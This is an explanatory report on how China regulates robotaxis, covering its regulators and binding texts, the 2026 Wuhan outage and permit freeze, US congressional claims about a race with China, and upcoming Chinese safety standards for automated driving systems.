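# How China regulates robotaxis and what this shows about its approach to AI safety

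## Robotaxis, their regulators and what counts as caution

A robotaxi is a taxi that software drives. The software, sensors and computers together form an automated driving system, which does all the driving within stated conditions, such as a particular district or a top speed. A staff member may ride along or watch from a control centre. China has one of the world's largest robotaxi fleets. In the United States the best-known service is Waymo, a sister company of Google, which carries passengers in fully driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026). Does China allow robotaxis onto its roads faster than Western countries do, or does it restrict them more?

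It is easy to find evidence both that China is cautious about robotaxis and that it is not. On 21 April 2026, the US law firm Sidley wrote in *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) that few if any countries had pushed autonomous vehicles as aggressively, and cited an estimate that 500,000 robotaxis would be on Chinese roads by 2030. Eight days later, The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that China had stopped issuing new licences after dozens of robotaxis stalled in Wuhan. Both can be true, because "cautious" may describe how a country admits vehicles, how many people it makes companies employ to watch them, or how it reacts when they fail.

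### Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. China has a close counterpart in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Taxonomy of Driving Automation for Vehicles* (2021). The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* gives a good test for it: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

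A car with Level 2 driver assistance keeps to its lane and holds its distance from the car in front, but the person at the wheel is still driving, watching the road and braking if another vehicle cuts in. As of July 2026, 70.5 percent of new passenger cars in China had Level 2, according to Xinhua's *China cultivates robust ecosystem for intelligent connected vehicles* (2026).

An electric sedan from the carmaker Changan, which can drive itself in traffic jams on Chongqing's Inner Ring Expressway, is an example of Level 3 automation. The industry ministry approved the model in December 2025. *China approves first L3 autonomous passenger cars for limited public deployment* (Monika, 2025) reports that it may drive itself only in congested traffic, in a single lane, at no more than 50 km/h and on named roads. When the car reaches one of these limits, it prompts the person behind the wheel to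 take over, and that person must do so. The ministry approved a second model, from the Beijing carmaker BAIC, on the same day. Thirty of these cars began running on Beijing expressways in January 2026 and had covered just over 150,000 kilometres by mid-October, which is very little.

In *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026), reporters for the state-run newspaper Global Times followed a Beijing resident named Zhou on a Level 4 taxi ride. She ordered the car by phone outside a subway station in the suburb of Yizhuang. It pulled over, she got in, and it rejoined the traffic with no one in the driver's seat.

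The Chinese taxonomy reserves driverless dispatch for vehicles at Level 4 or above whose operating conditions cover the entire journey, because a Level 3 system depends on a person to respond when it requests help. A Level 4 system may also request help, but if nobody responds it must bring the vehicle to safety by itself, for instance by pulling over or stopping. This is called the minimal-risk response. A Level 3 taxi would still need somebody with a driver's duties, so it would not save the company any wages. Moving that person to a control room would not raise the taxi to Level 4, since the taxonomy allows the Level 3 standby person to be outside the vehicle.

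Chinese statistics often don't make these distinctions. The usual official term, "intelligent connected vehicle", covers everything from family cars with driver assistance to robotaxis. Xinhua's national totals (more than 20,000 test and demonstration licences, over 57,000 kilometres of open roads, more than 220 million test kilometres) are for that whole class. Beijing's demonstration zone accounts for 70 million of the test kilometres, and its fleet includes delivery vehicles, street sweepers and patrol vehicles as well as taxis. None of these figures measures how far robotaxis have driven with nobody on board.

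### Who runs robotaxis and who regulates them

Three companies dominate China's robotaxi industry. The largest, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026), is Apollo Go, which belongs to the internet company Baidu. The other two, Pony.ai and WeRide, are specialist firms. All three run large programmes in cities including Wuhan, Chongqing, Shenzhen and Guangzhou. Carmakers are now entering the industry too. In October 2026 Xpeng obtained a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) described this as the last major test before approval for full commercial service.

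No single regulator licenses a robotaxi. The work divides roughly like this:

| Body | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Which vehicle models companies may make and sell (product admission); drafting of most vehicle standards |
| Ministry of Public Security | Number plates, traffic rules and crash investigation, through the traffic police |
| Ministry of Transport | Carrying passengers or freight for money, including operators' duties and staffing |
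| Ministry of Natural Resources | Mapping, and the location data that vehicles collect |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Personal data, and transfers of data abroad |
| State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration | Issue of national standards; product recalls |
| City governments | Which roads are open, which companies may test or carry passengers there, and on what terms |

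Cities are important regulators, although they are at the bottom of the table. Shenzhen adopted the first full set of rules in 2022, and An's *Over 50 Chinese Cities Issue Self-Driving, Intelligent Connected Vehicle Rules* reports that more than 50 cities had their own rules by January 2025. Cities grant permits in stages, from driving without public passengers to trial commercial service. The ministries both regulate automated vehicles and promote them. MIIT decides which models may go on sale and also leads the effort to spread their use. In September 2026, it and eight other agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration, issued an industry plan to 2030 that calls for large-scale use of automated vehicles and a safety record substantially better than that of human drivers.

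### Which Chinese texts are binding

Much confusion about Chinese rules comes from treating every official document as a law. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks the different kinds of legislation. The Constitution is highest, followed by laws passed by the Congress or its Standing Committee, then administrative regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet. All of these outrank local regulations, which provincial and city congresses pass, and the formal rules that ministries and local governments make.

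It is less clear whether a city's regulation or a ministry's rule ranks higher. Where the two conflict and it is unclear which applies, the State Council may decide in favour of the city's regulation. If it prefers the ministry's rule, it must refer the matter to the Standing Committee, so a ministry cannot overrule a city congress just by issuing a rule.

Cities have also been able to legislate before the national government. Where there is no national law on a subject, local congresses may pass their own, but any provisions that contradict a later national law lapse. Special economic zones such as Shenzhen can also adapt national laws within the zone, with authorisation. This is why Shenzhen, Beijing and, from 1 November 2026, Chongqing have legislation on automated driving while the national Road Traffic Safety Law still has no chapter on it.

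A large body of notices, opinions, guidelines and local measures, which lawyers call normative documents, ranks below all of this. The unofficial guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) explains that they bind in practice but generally may not create new licences or penalties. The Library of Congress (2014) warned researchers that a text headed "measures" or "provisions" may be a State Council regulation, a ministry's rule or a normative document, so the reader has to check who issued it to know its rank.

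A separate law governs technical standards. SESEC, a European standards project in China, has translated it into English as *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017). Nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails a mandatory national standard, marked GB. The state only encourages companies to follow recommended standards, marked GB/T, but one can become compulsory for a company if a permit or contract requires it.

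In August 2026 the Congress published a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law for comment. Commentators may quote its nine articles on automated vehicles as Chinese law, but they are proposals with no legal force, and the final text may differ. China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, is finished and dated 30 July 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 July 2027. Until then its predecessor, a recommended standard, remains in place.

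"Trial" measures do apply, but they are usually low-ranking normative documents with an expiry date, and officials use them to find out what works. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require a safety officer on board every Level 3 and Level 4 taxi. They allow remote supervision only for "fully autonomous" taxis, which in the Chinese taxonomy means Level 5. The guidelines cover only vehicles that already have product admission, so they do not make all Level 4 taxis without staff on board illegal in China. Separate trial rules from 2021 govern testing and demonstration, and Shanghai's measures of October 2026 expressly provide for driverless vehicles that are monitored remotely. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University had found no final version of the guidelines when it published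 its translation, two years after they came out.

### Five questions that define caution

The size of a fleet is a bad measure of caution. A fleet may grow quickly because officials check little, or because the cars pass demanding checks. A better approach is to ask separately what a country's rules require and what its officials require.

1. Does a company need permission before it puts vehicles on the road? US federal law lets makers certify their own vehicles, and the states differ. Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*, found that Georgia and North Carolina ask for little beyond legal compliance, registration and insurance, while California and Texas demand a permit. Even a permit can mean very different things: the requirements in Texas are brief, and California has separate permits for each phase and two agencies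 that must both agree.

2. Who must prove that the system is safe? A maker may simply declare it. It may have to submit a safety case, which is a documented argument with evidence, or hand the vehicle to an outside laboratory. China's coming mandatory standard combines a review of the maker's safety file with confirmation tests, and the benchmark is a qualified and attentive human driver.

3. How much human backup must the company provide? At one end is a staff member in every car; at the other, a remote safety officer who minds several. Shanghai starts from one remote officer per vehicle and may allow one for three. Such ratios are easy to compare, though they leave open what an officer can actually do from a desk when a car gets into trouble.

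4. How fast and how widely can a regulator stop a service? One city may suspend one company, or a ministry may halt a whole industry. Powers on paper and stops that really happened are separate evidence here, and the second kind is stronger.

5. Does the public learn of failures? A duty to report to officials is only part of the way there. The Chinese transport guidelines have operators report defects to local departments and provinces report to the ministry every year. They also want inspectors to publish the results of random spot checks, but that is some way short of a public list of crashes.

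A country can do well on one question and badly on the next. China scores high on the fourth, because a breakdown at one company in one city halted the whole industry's expansion within weeks. In March 2026 around 100 Apollo Go cars stopped on the streets of Wuhan, stranding some passengers in fast-moving traffic. MIIT and two other agencies called in officials from the cities with robotaxis or pilot schemes and told local governments to review their own operations. According to *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*, a Reuters story in The Standard, the resulting freeze kept companies from adding robotaxis, starting pilots or entering new cities. Baidu's Wuhan service stopped while local authorities investigated.

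The same episode scores low on the fifth question. News of the freeze came from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. Reuters could not immediately verify it, and the industry, transport and public security ministries did not immediately answer its faxed questions. News of the thaw also came partly from companies. Xpeng announced its Guangzhou licence on social media in October, and on 1 December Monika (2026), in *Pony.ai secures autonomous vehicle testing permits in Changsha*, reported that Pony.ai had new road-test permits in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province.

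## What Western politicians and companies say about China's rules

In Washington, China's robotaxis come up mostly as a reason to change American law. Congress worked on several bills about automated vehicles in 2025 and 2026, and witness after witness told its committees that the country was in a race. Three claims run together in this talk:

- China deploys automated vehicles faster than the United States.
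- It deploys them faster because its rules are lax.
- The United States must therefore loosen its own rules.

Someone can believe that China is faster and still think its rules are strict. Hardly any of the witnesses described the rules.

### Who said what, and for which policy

On 24 April 2025 the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, said that the United States was "in a race with China to out-innovate". He was announcing a plan to trim crash reporting and widen a scheme that lets companies run vehicles that don't meet federal safety standards, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Automated Vehicle Framework* (2025). The scheme had previously covered only imported vehicles. Duffy did not mention anything that China does.

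In its *Letter for the Record* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, told a House subcommittee on 13 January 2026 that China leads on automated vehicles in miles driven, total rides, truckloads and vehicles in operation. It wanted Congress to pass the SELF DRIVE Act. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), the bill would set safety standards, override state laws on automated vehicles and let makers leave out steering wheels.

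The Chamber's only source for China's lead is a trade article from October 2024, which may have been right at the time. MacroPolo's *Autonomous Driving* (2025), an analysis from a US think tank, reports more than seven million rides for Baidu by July 2024 and five million for Waymo. But by the end of 2025 Waymo had passed 20 million rides.

Hilary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents nearly all the major carmakers, supported the same bill at the same hearing but gave a different account of China. In *Written Testimony of Hilary Cain*, Cain (2026) argued that China's strength lies in "coordinated national strategies" that align regulation, infrastructure and deployment. She said the United States could lose its lead "not because our technology lags, but because our policies do".

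Three weeks later the Senate held its own hearing. The Senate Commerce Committee's notice, *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026), mentions "the race with China" in its second sentence. The chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by saying that China was "moving aggressively to deploy autonomous transportation at scale", according to the transcript, *Hearings to examine the future of self-driving cars* (2026). He wanted a single federal standard to replace the states' differing ones.

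Waymo's chief safety officer was among the witnesses. Peña (2026), in *Written Testimony*, said that the largest fleets in the world after Waymo's are Chinese, and that Chinese companies will set the world's safety standards if Congress doesn't act. He asked for an end to rules that require steering wheels and pedals, but also for new burdens: Congress should make every manufacturer document a safety case and set up a national database of crashes and mileage. China's upcoming mandatory standard will also require a safety case.

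Jeff Farrah, who heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, told a House hearing in June 2025 that "we are fighting with one hand tied behind our back" (Carrier Management, 2025). In his Senate testimony, Farrah (2026) repeated the line and blamed the lack of a federal framework. But he also called the United States the global leader and said it "should not seek to emulate Chinese policy."

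In *Testimony of Lars Moravy* (2026), Tesla's head of vehicle engineering warned that unless the United States leads, China will be "the dominant manufacturer of transportation for the 21st Century". He urged Congress to modernise federal rules that hold companies back.

None of these seven statements attributes China's speed to lax rules. That claim appears in the wider argument about AI. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race. Slashdot's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Says China 'Will Win' AI Race With US* reproduces the passage in which the newspaper gave lower energy costs and "looser regulations" as the reasons. "Looser regulations" is the newspaper's paraphrase. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025), Huang's quoted remarks on regulation are about America, where he feared "50 new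 regulations" from the states. Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Says China 'Will Win' the Global AI Race* replied that there was no federal AI regulation to begin with.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts Shenzhen's rules, which hold the operating company rather than the manufacturer responsible for an accident, with a US$243 million award against Tesla in an American case. The comparison is weak because a company still pays under Shenzhen's rules, and the Tesla case concerned Autopilot, a system that assists a human driver.

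| Speaker | China deploys faster? | Because its rules are lax? | Change wanted in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy, U.S. Department of Transportation | Only "a race" | No | More exemptions, lighter crash reporting |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Yes | No | Federal law that overrides state rules |
| Cain, carmakers | Moving fast, but the US leads | No, because its policy is coordinated | The same federal law |
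| Cruz, Senate Commerce Committee | Moving "aggressively" | No | One federal standard |
| Peña, Waymo | Growing fast, but behind Waymo | No, credits state support | Safety case, crash database, no compulsory steering wheel |
| Farrah, industry association | Growing fast, but the US leads | No, credits government support | Federal framework |
| Moravy, Tesla | A future danger | No | Modernised federal standards |
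| Huang, on AI in general | Will win | Yes, in the newspaper's paraphrase | Fewer state rules |

The speakers disagree about whether China or America is ahead, but they want much the same law. Some say America must catch up, and others say it must protect its lead. Their views on who is ahead are therefore probably not why they support the law.

The claim that China moves faster because its rules are lax is rare, but it matters for American policy. If it is true, loosening American rules is a natural response. If China's speed comes from subsidies or coordination, as Cain and Farrah say, the comparison instead supports spending money or adopting a single national rulebook, which could be strict.

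The *Autonomous Vehicle Acceleration Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, makes the case for changing American standards without mentioning China. Its findings are that federal standards assume a human driver and that this may delay technology that saves lives.

One witness at the Senate hearing disputed the link between state rules and losing to China. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, Smith (2026) argued that overriding the states "would not necessarily improve global competitiveness". He said the American industry is flourishing because of research the federal government funded decades ago. Some companies choose California for its certainty, others choose Texas for its flexibility, and Waymo has chosen both.

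### Western accounts of a stricter China

Commentators who are not asking Congress for a law tend to describe China differently. *China catching up to US on autonomous driving tech, experts warn*, a June 2026 article in the Miami Herald, quotes Jeremy Carlson of the research firm S&P Global Mobility, who described the Chinese approach as "ask for permission, then forgiveness" and the American one as "do what you like and be prepared for the consequences". The article uses driver assistance as its example. Since late 2025, cars in China have had to issue a warning and slow down or pull over if the driver's hands leave the wheel for more than a minute, while General Motors and Ford sell hands-free systems in the United States.

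Tesla had first-hand experience of China's strict rules, but Moravy's written testimony to the senators does not mention them. In early 2025 MacroPolo described the company as stuck because it wanted to train its software on its American supercomputers, but Chinese law required it to process the driving data inside China. In May 2026 Tesla announced that its driver-assistance system was available in China, though approval for its whole fleet was still pending.

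MacroPolo and Sidley disagree about how centralised China's regulation is. Sidley's lawyers called it "fragmented, opaque, and often dictated at the municipal level", which is closer to the truth, since a robotaxi company still needs a permit from each city it enters. MacroPolo thought China was ahead partly because it had a national framework that gave approved operators access to a market of 1.4 billion people. It contrasted this with the United States, where each state has its own process.

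Sidley's note is the most useful of these accounts because it covers some retreats as well as China's aggressive push. Beijing and other cities had pulled back, and in 2025 the industry ministry banned certain operations, including unregulated public testing. The note explains that both can happen because the Chinese draft standard used many undefined words, such as "reasonable" and "sufficient", which gives the officials who grant product admission a lot of discretion. They can hurry a company along or hold it back, so opaque rules don't prove that regulators are cautious.

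Paul Gong, who covers Chinese carmakers for the bank UBS, made a similar point in The Wire China's *A Slow but Steady Acceleration*. He said policy is "always swinging" between the hope that robotaxis will raise productivity and the fear that companies are deploying them too quickly. Part of that fear is about drivers' jobs, so observers in Washington can't tell from a pause alone whether it is meant to protect taxi drivers or pedestrians.

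### The race argument at its strongest

None of the speakers sets out the race argument in full. It assumes that whoever first builds the most capable AI gains an economic and military advantage that others can't easily win back, that safety rules slow development, and that China will press ahead whatever the United States does. If so, an American rule that slows American companies wouldn't prevent the dangerous system, because someone else would build it, and the country that would have taken more care would lose its influence over how. Even someone who fears AI above everything else should then oppose restraint by one side alone.

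This version of the argument can hold even if China isn't reckless. It allows for safety rules that cause little delay and for an agreement that binds both countries. But it does depend on several facts about China.

This argument holds only if Chinese rules slow Chinese companies less than comparable American rules would slow American ones. Robotaxis provide good evidence against its cruder versions, since officials halted the whole industry's expansion after the Wuhan breakdown. A defender can answer that officials were issuing new permits again by the autumn, so the halt delayed the companies by months, not years.

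The argument also requires China to be close enough behind for an American delay to matter, and this condition is better supported. The Wire China reports that Pony.ai and WeRide are at "near-parity" with Waymo in most categories, although Waymo still leads in driving performance.

People who describe AI as a race with China also usually assume that China's restraint doesn't depend on anyone else's. Robotaxi rules provide little direct evidence about this, but what there is suggests the opposite. The law firm Sidley found that parts of China's draft standard relied heavily on a pending United Nations regulation, and it expected common standards to put pressure on American regulators. Regulators who borrow from each other may also respond to each other, though borrowing a technical test is a much smaller step than agreeing to slow down.

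Finally, the race argument requires cars to be a fair guide to AI. Farrah told the Senate that they are "physical AI" and that leadership in one advances leadership in the other. But being first is much less of an advantage for robotaxis than for the most powerful AI models. MacroPolo expects the American and Chinese markets to be separate because each government distrusts the other's vehicles, so an American delay would not put Baidu's cars in Phoenix. The companies would compete over places like London and Abu Dhabi. Those markets are worth a lot of money, but this is ordinary trade competition, so someone who accepts the race argument for the most powerful models need not accept it for robotaxis.

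### What the speakers had to gain and what they left out

All the company witnesses stood to gain from selling a product or keeping out a rival. Bloomberg Government reports that the industry group representing Waymo had pushed for the SELF DRIVE Act against resistance from unions. Peña also endorsed the American ban on Chinese driving software, which shuts Waymo's main foreign competitors out of its home market. At the same time, Waymo was working with Zeekr, a subsidiary of the Chinese carmaker Geely, on a vehicle for its own fleet, and Carscoops reports that Senator Bernie Moreno challenged Peña about it at the hearing. Huang spoke just after the Trump administration had kept its ban on selling Nvidia's best chips to China. These interests help to predict which facts the witnesses would leave out, though they don't make what the witnesses said false.

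Farrah's testimony shows how that happens. He told the senators that China wanted a fifth of new cars to have Level 4 automation by 2030, and that its transport ministry had released rules in 2022 to bring driverless travel to market. His source for both was a Nikkei Asia article headlined "China's self-driving car push hits legal and cost roadblocks", but he mentioned none of the roadblocks. For China's ambition to lead the world by 2035, he cited a Los Angeles Times story of 27 October 2025. He did not mention that the government had only just resumed issuing robotaxi test permits after a halt, as reported in what appears to be the same story in Claims Journal (2025).

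Figures from people with no stake in the bills can be less accurate. The Lowy Institute says robotaxis make up almost six percent of China's three million licensed taxis, which would be nearly 180,000 cars. By Farrah's count, Baidu, the largest operator, had about 1,700.

None of the seven American statements quotes a Chinese law, standard or permit condition. Sidley's lawyers did go through the 62-page draft standard, but using an AI-generated translation.

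## National rules for approving automated vehicles

Automated vehicles can reach public roads in China by a trial route or a product route. On the trial route, a city gives a company temporary permission to test its vehicles and later to carry passengers in them. On the product route, the industry ministry (MIIT) admits a vehicle model, and the police then register cars of that model. The two Level 3 sedans admitted in December 2025 took the product route, while robotaxis have mostly used the trial route.

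The best-known national texts of 2026 mainly concern the product route. In early December 2026 the main texts stood as follows:

| Text | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Document 97 of 2021 | Road testing and demonstration | In force, on a trial basis |
| Pilot of November 2023 | Product admission and road use | Running; two Level 3 models admitted in 2025 |
| GB 44495-2024 and GB 44496-2024 | Cybersecurity and software updates | In force; new models must comply since July 2026 |
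| GB/T 44721-2024 | General requirements for automated driving systems | In force until July 2027, but voluntary |
| GB 44721-2026 | Safety of Level 3 and Level 4 systems | Issued; binding from 1 July 2027 |
| Revised Road Traffic Safety Law | Nine articles on automated vehicles | Draft; first reading only |
| Standard for the traffic-rules test | How to test whether a car obeys traffic law | Draft |
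| Industry plan for 2026-2030 | Goals for use and safety | Issued; a policy document |

### Trial permits under the 2021 specification

The trial route is based on a specification that MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Transport issued jointly in 2021. Officials often cite it by its number, document 97, and cities still base their rules on it. For example, Xiamen's draft *Implementing Rules for Road Testing, Demonstration Application and Demonstration Operation* (Xiamen Industry and Information Technology Bureau, 2026) distinguishes three activities. A road test checks the automated driving functions on designated stretches of road that ordinary traffic also uses. In a demonstration application, vehicles carry people or goods on such roads as a trial, and in a demonstration operation they do so as a business. The title of document 97 mentions only the first two, which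 suggests that cities did more than the ministries to develop the commercial stage.

Xiamen's draft divides the work among three city agencies. The industry bureau coordinates and checks vehicles against MIIT's lists of admitted models. The transport bureau oversees the commercial stage. The traffic police issue temporary number plates and handle crashes.

Shenzhen's 2022 testing rules are also based on document 97. When the city set out to revise them, its transport bureau explained in its *Drafting Note* on the revised rules that Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou kept updating theirs and that driving with nobody in the car had become a focus of competition. According to the note, by 2024 China had opened about 9,800 kilometres of road to fully driverless vehicles and granted just over 710 licences for them. These figures are more useful for robotaxis than the totals for all intelligent connected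 vehicles.

The ministries can still add national requirements. Since 1 July 2026, a Ministry of Public Security standard, GA/T 2388-2026, has set out how vehicles on trial should behave in traffic. It covers Levels 3 to 5, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. It is only recommended, so a company has to follow it only if a city writes it into the permit.

### The 2023 pilot and the first Level 3 models

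In November 2023 MIIT and other ministries opened a pilot for the product route, covering both the admission of a model and its use on the road. Cities then wrote their own measures for the pilot. The Chongqing Economy and Information Commission's *Trial Measures for the Pilot on Admission and Road Use of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2023) came out on 23 December 2023, and five other city departments signed it, including the police and the transport and telecoms regulators. The measures cite national laws on road traffic, highways, cybersecurity, data security and work safety, and existing rules on product admission and vehicle registration. Chongqing had no national law on automated driving to cite, so it had to fit automated cars into laws written for other purposes.

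Two years passed before MIIT admitted the first two models. The conditions it set are better evidence of caution than the delay, since the makers may not have had a system ready any sooner. MIIT allowed the Changan sedan to drive itself only in traffic jams on named roads, which leaves its system very little to do. Because this was a decision about an actual car, it shows more about how the ministry behaves than a paragraph in a standard does.

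Both models are Level 3, so neither could serve as a driverless taxi.

### What GB 44721-2026 will require

MIIT started work on a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems in 2025. SESEC's *MIIT Call for Comments on Five Mandatory Vehicle Standards* (2026) reports that the public draft came out on 12 February 2026 and that the standard is compulsory because of concern about the safety of self-driving cars. The public had two months to comment on that draft and one week to comment on a near-final draft in June. LexisNexis' *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) lists 18 changes from the 2024 standard, including tests of the safety case and specific requirements for Level 4 functions. The final version came out on 30 July.

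The 2024 standard already covered how a system drives and what happens when it cannot continue (Code of China, *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle*, 2024), but it had no legal force (Xiao and Ge, *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

Most English accounts of the new standard are based on one statement that MIIT released on 4 August. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) and The Standard's *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles* (2026) both summarise it, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The ministry's own explanation is the most detailed account, and Zhitong Finance's *The mandatory national standard "Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving Systems"* (2026) contains a machine translation of it. MIIT was in charge of the drafting, so it is a good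 source for what the standard covers but a weak one for how hard the standard will be to pass.

The standard applies to cars, buses and trucks with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. It excludes automated parking, for which MIIT is drafting a separate standard. The duties fall on the vehicle's manufacturer, which for a robotaxi is often a different company from the one that wrote the driving software or runs the service.

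A manufacturer will have to manage safety during design, development and production, and after the vehicle is on the road. The ministry divides this work into safety policy, risk management, safety assurance and safety improvement. Inspectors will examine the company's ability to do this work as well as its vehicle. Examining both is sensible because a car that passes a test in 2027 may be running quite different software in 2029.

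Another mandatory standard, GB 44496-2024, already requires makers to have a system for managing software updates, including over-the-air updates. The June draft of GB 44721-2026 also added criteria for deciding when two vehicles count as the same type. These criteria matter to a robotaxi company that changes its sensors or computers every couple of years, because they help determine whether an existing approval still covers the new version.

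The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, the documented argument for a vehicle's safety that Waymo's Peña wanted Congress to require from every maker. IGARR's *China* (2026), a summary of the draft, lists assessing this document as one of three ways to check compliance, along with reviewing the company's safety processes and running the tests. A safety case can cover events too rare to turn up in any test, such as a sensor failing at the moment a child runs into the road. But the manufacturer writes it, and inspectors may approve a long, tidy file if they don't know enough to notice what is missing.

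Manufacturers must test the system in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads while they develop and verify it. Outside laboratories then run confirmation tests in the same three settings, following three recommended national standards. The simulation standard, GB/T 47025-2026, took effect only in January 2026. It covers the credibility of the simulation tools as well as the tests themselves, because a test in which simulated pedestrians always behave predictably would prove very little. Confirmation tests check a sample of the manufacturer's claims about its vehicle, but they can't establish how often it will crash over millions of kilometres.

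Many newer driving systems are harder to examine in this way because they use an end-to-end design, in which a neural network turns camera images more or less directly into steering and braking. An inspector can't go through such a network and find the rule for giving way at a junction. On 10 November 2026 the national committee for vehicle standards published drafts of six guidance documents on AI in cars. Two cover developing and testing end-to-end systems, and another covers assessing and governing AI risks. The drafts are open for comment until 10 December, and the final versions will not be compulsory.

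#### The human benchmark

Under the standard, the system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver, and must not expose its users or other people on the road to unreasonable risk. On paper, this is a higher bar than matching the average driver, since some drivers are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

But MIIT's explanation gives no crash rate and no number of kilometres. The standard instead sets requirements for different driving scenarios, where a human benchmark makes most sense. If a van pulls out 30 metres ahead, an examiner can ask whether a competent driver would have braked in time. An attentive driver's annual crash rate is much harder to estimate, because police records include crashes by drivers who weren't attentive. The explanation doesn't define "unreasonable" either, so a lot may depend on the officials who decide on admission.

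Level 3 cars must also monitor whether the person behind the wheel is able to take over. Makers will have to tell buyers the system's level, what it cannot do and when the driver's role changes. They must give this information in places such as their website and the car's screen, as well as in the handbook. These duties matter more for a family car than for a robotaxi, whose passengers don't have to take over the driving.

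#### Remote assistance and lost connections

The final text also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode. This is one of the most important parts for robotaxis, because their only human backup is usually a person in a control centre. But a Level 4 system has to cope when nobody answers its request for help, for example because the connection is lost.

A robotaxi that loses its link to the control centre may either keep driving, if it doesn't need help, or carry out a minimal-risk response, such as pulling over. The standard specifies what must trigger this response and how the vehicle must perform it. MIIT's explanation doesn't give the details, such as how long a car may wait for the connection to return.

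One series of recommended telecoms standards, on remote driving over 5G, covers emergency takeovers and the control of automated taxis from the cloud. Two more, in force since September 2026, cover how to deploy and test 5G networks for automated driving and what performance those networks need.

In the Wuhan breakdown of March 2026, the cars stopped, some of them in fast-moving traffic. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet street, but it can be the worst option in the middle lane of an elevated road. The first public draft of GB 44721-2026 came out the month before the breakdown, so the standard was not a response to it. Approval under the standard covers one vehicle model at a time, and a track test on one car doesn't show what happens when 100 cars fail together.

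#### How MIIT will enforce it

MIIT will enforce the standard through product admission, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026). New models must comply from 1 July 2027. The February draft gave already approved models until the thirteenth month after that date, in mid-2028.

The text gives MIIT the power to reject a weak system, but it doesn't show that the ministry will use that power. Good evidence would be a model that MIIT turned down, or a maker that had to redo its safety case. The nearest thing so far is a one-year inspection campaign that MIIT, the police ministry and two other agencies launched on 27 August 2026. The inspections are meant to check, among other things, whether makers have tested their automated functions properly, whether advertising matches what the cars can do, and whether companies keep the logs that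 investigators need. In October the same four agencies proposed stricter safety assessments for new vehicle designs that expressly cover automated driving. The campaign at least commits officials to visiting factories, but its results will be better evidence of how strictly they enforce the rules.

### The draft Road Traffic Safety Law

In 2021, the police ministry published a proposal for revising the Road Traffic Safety Law. A bill did not reach the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress until 2026, when it had its first reading on 25 August. Public comments closed on 26 September. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* records no second reading as of 21 November. The Standing Committee normally considers a bill three times before voting, so the bill is unlikely to pass before 2027.

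An unofficial translation, *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*, contains the full chapter on automated vehicles. Article 95 supports testing, demonstrating and ordinarily using them on roads, as long as this is safe and orderly. It defines an automated vehicle as one that performs the whole driving task in place of the driver within its stated operating conditions. A vehicle counts as an ordinary car if its automated function is off or if it has only driver assistance.

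#### The traffic-rules test

Article 96 would add a new step before a model can go on sale. A maker or importer applying for admission would first have to get the vehicle through a test of whether it follows the traffic rules, run by a qualified testing body. This test is narrower in scope than GB 44721-2026, because a car can obey every rule and still be dangerous, for instance by braking hard whenever a plastic bag blows past. A car may also have a good reason to break a rule, such as crossing a solid line to get around a fallen cyclist, and the draft doesn't explain how testers should treat such cases.

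The test would also give the police a say in admission, which is MIIT's responsibility. Under Article 103, the Ministry of Public Security would lead the drafting of the detailed test rules. It is already preparing a mandatory standard on test content and methods, and released a draft for comment on 3 September 2026. Work on the standard began in January 2026 and is scheduled to take 18 months, and the standard would take effect a year after publication. If the schedule holds, makers will face the test around mid-2028, even if the law passes in 2027.

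#### Registration and the ban on use outside stated conditions

Cars of a model that passes would then go through ordinary vehicle registration. The draft gives the traffic police two working days to review each application and exempts new cars of an approved model from a separate safety inspection, so nearly all the scrutiny would happen before the first car is sold. For commercial vehicles, the police would also check the application against the operator's road transport licence, so a robotaxi company would still need a licence from the transport authorities.

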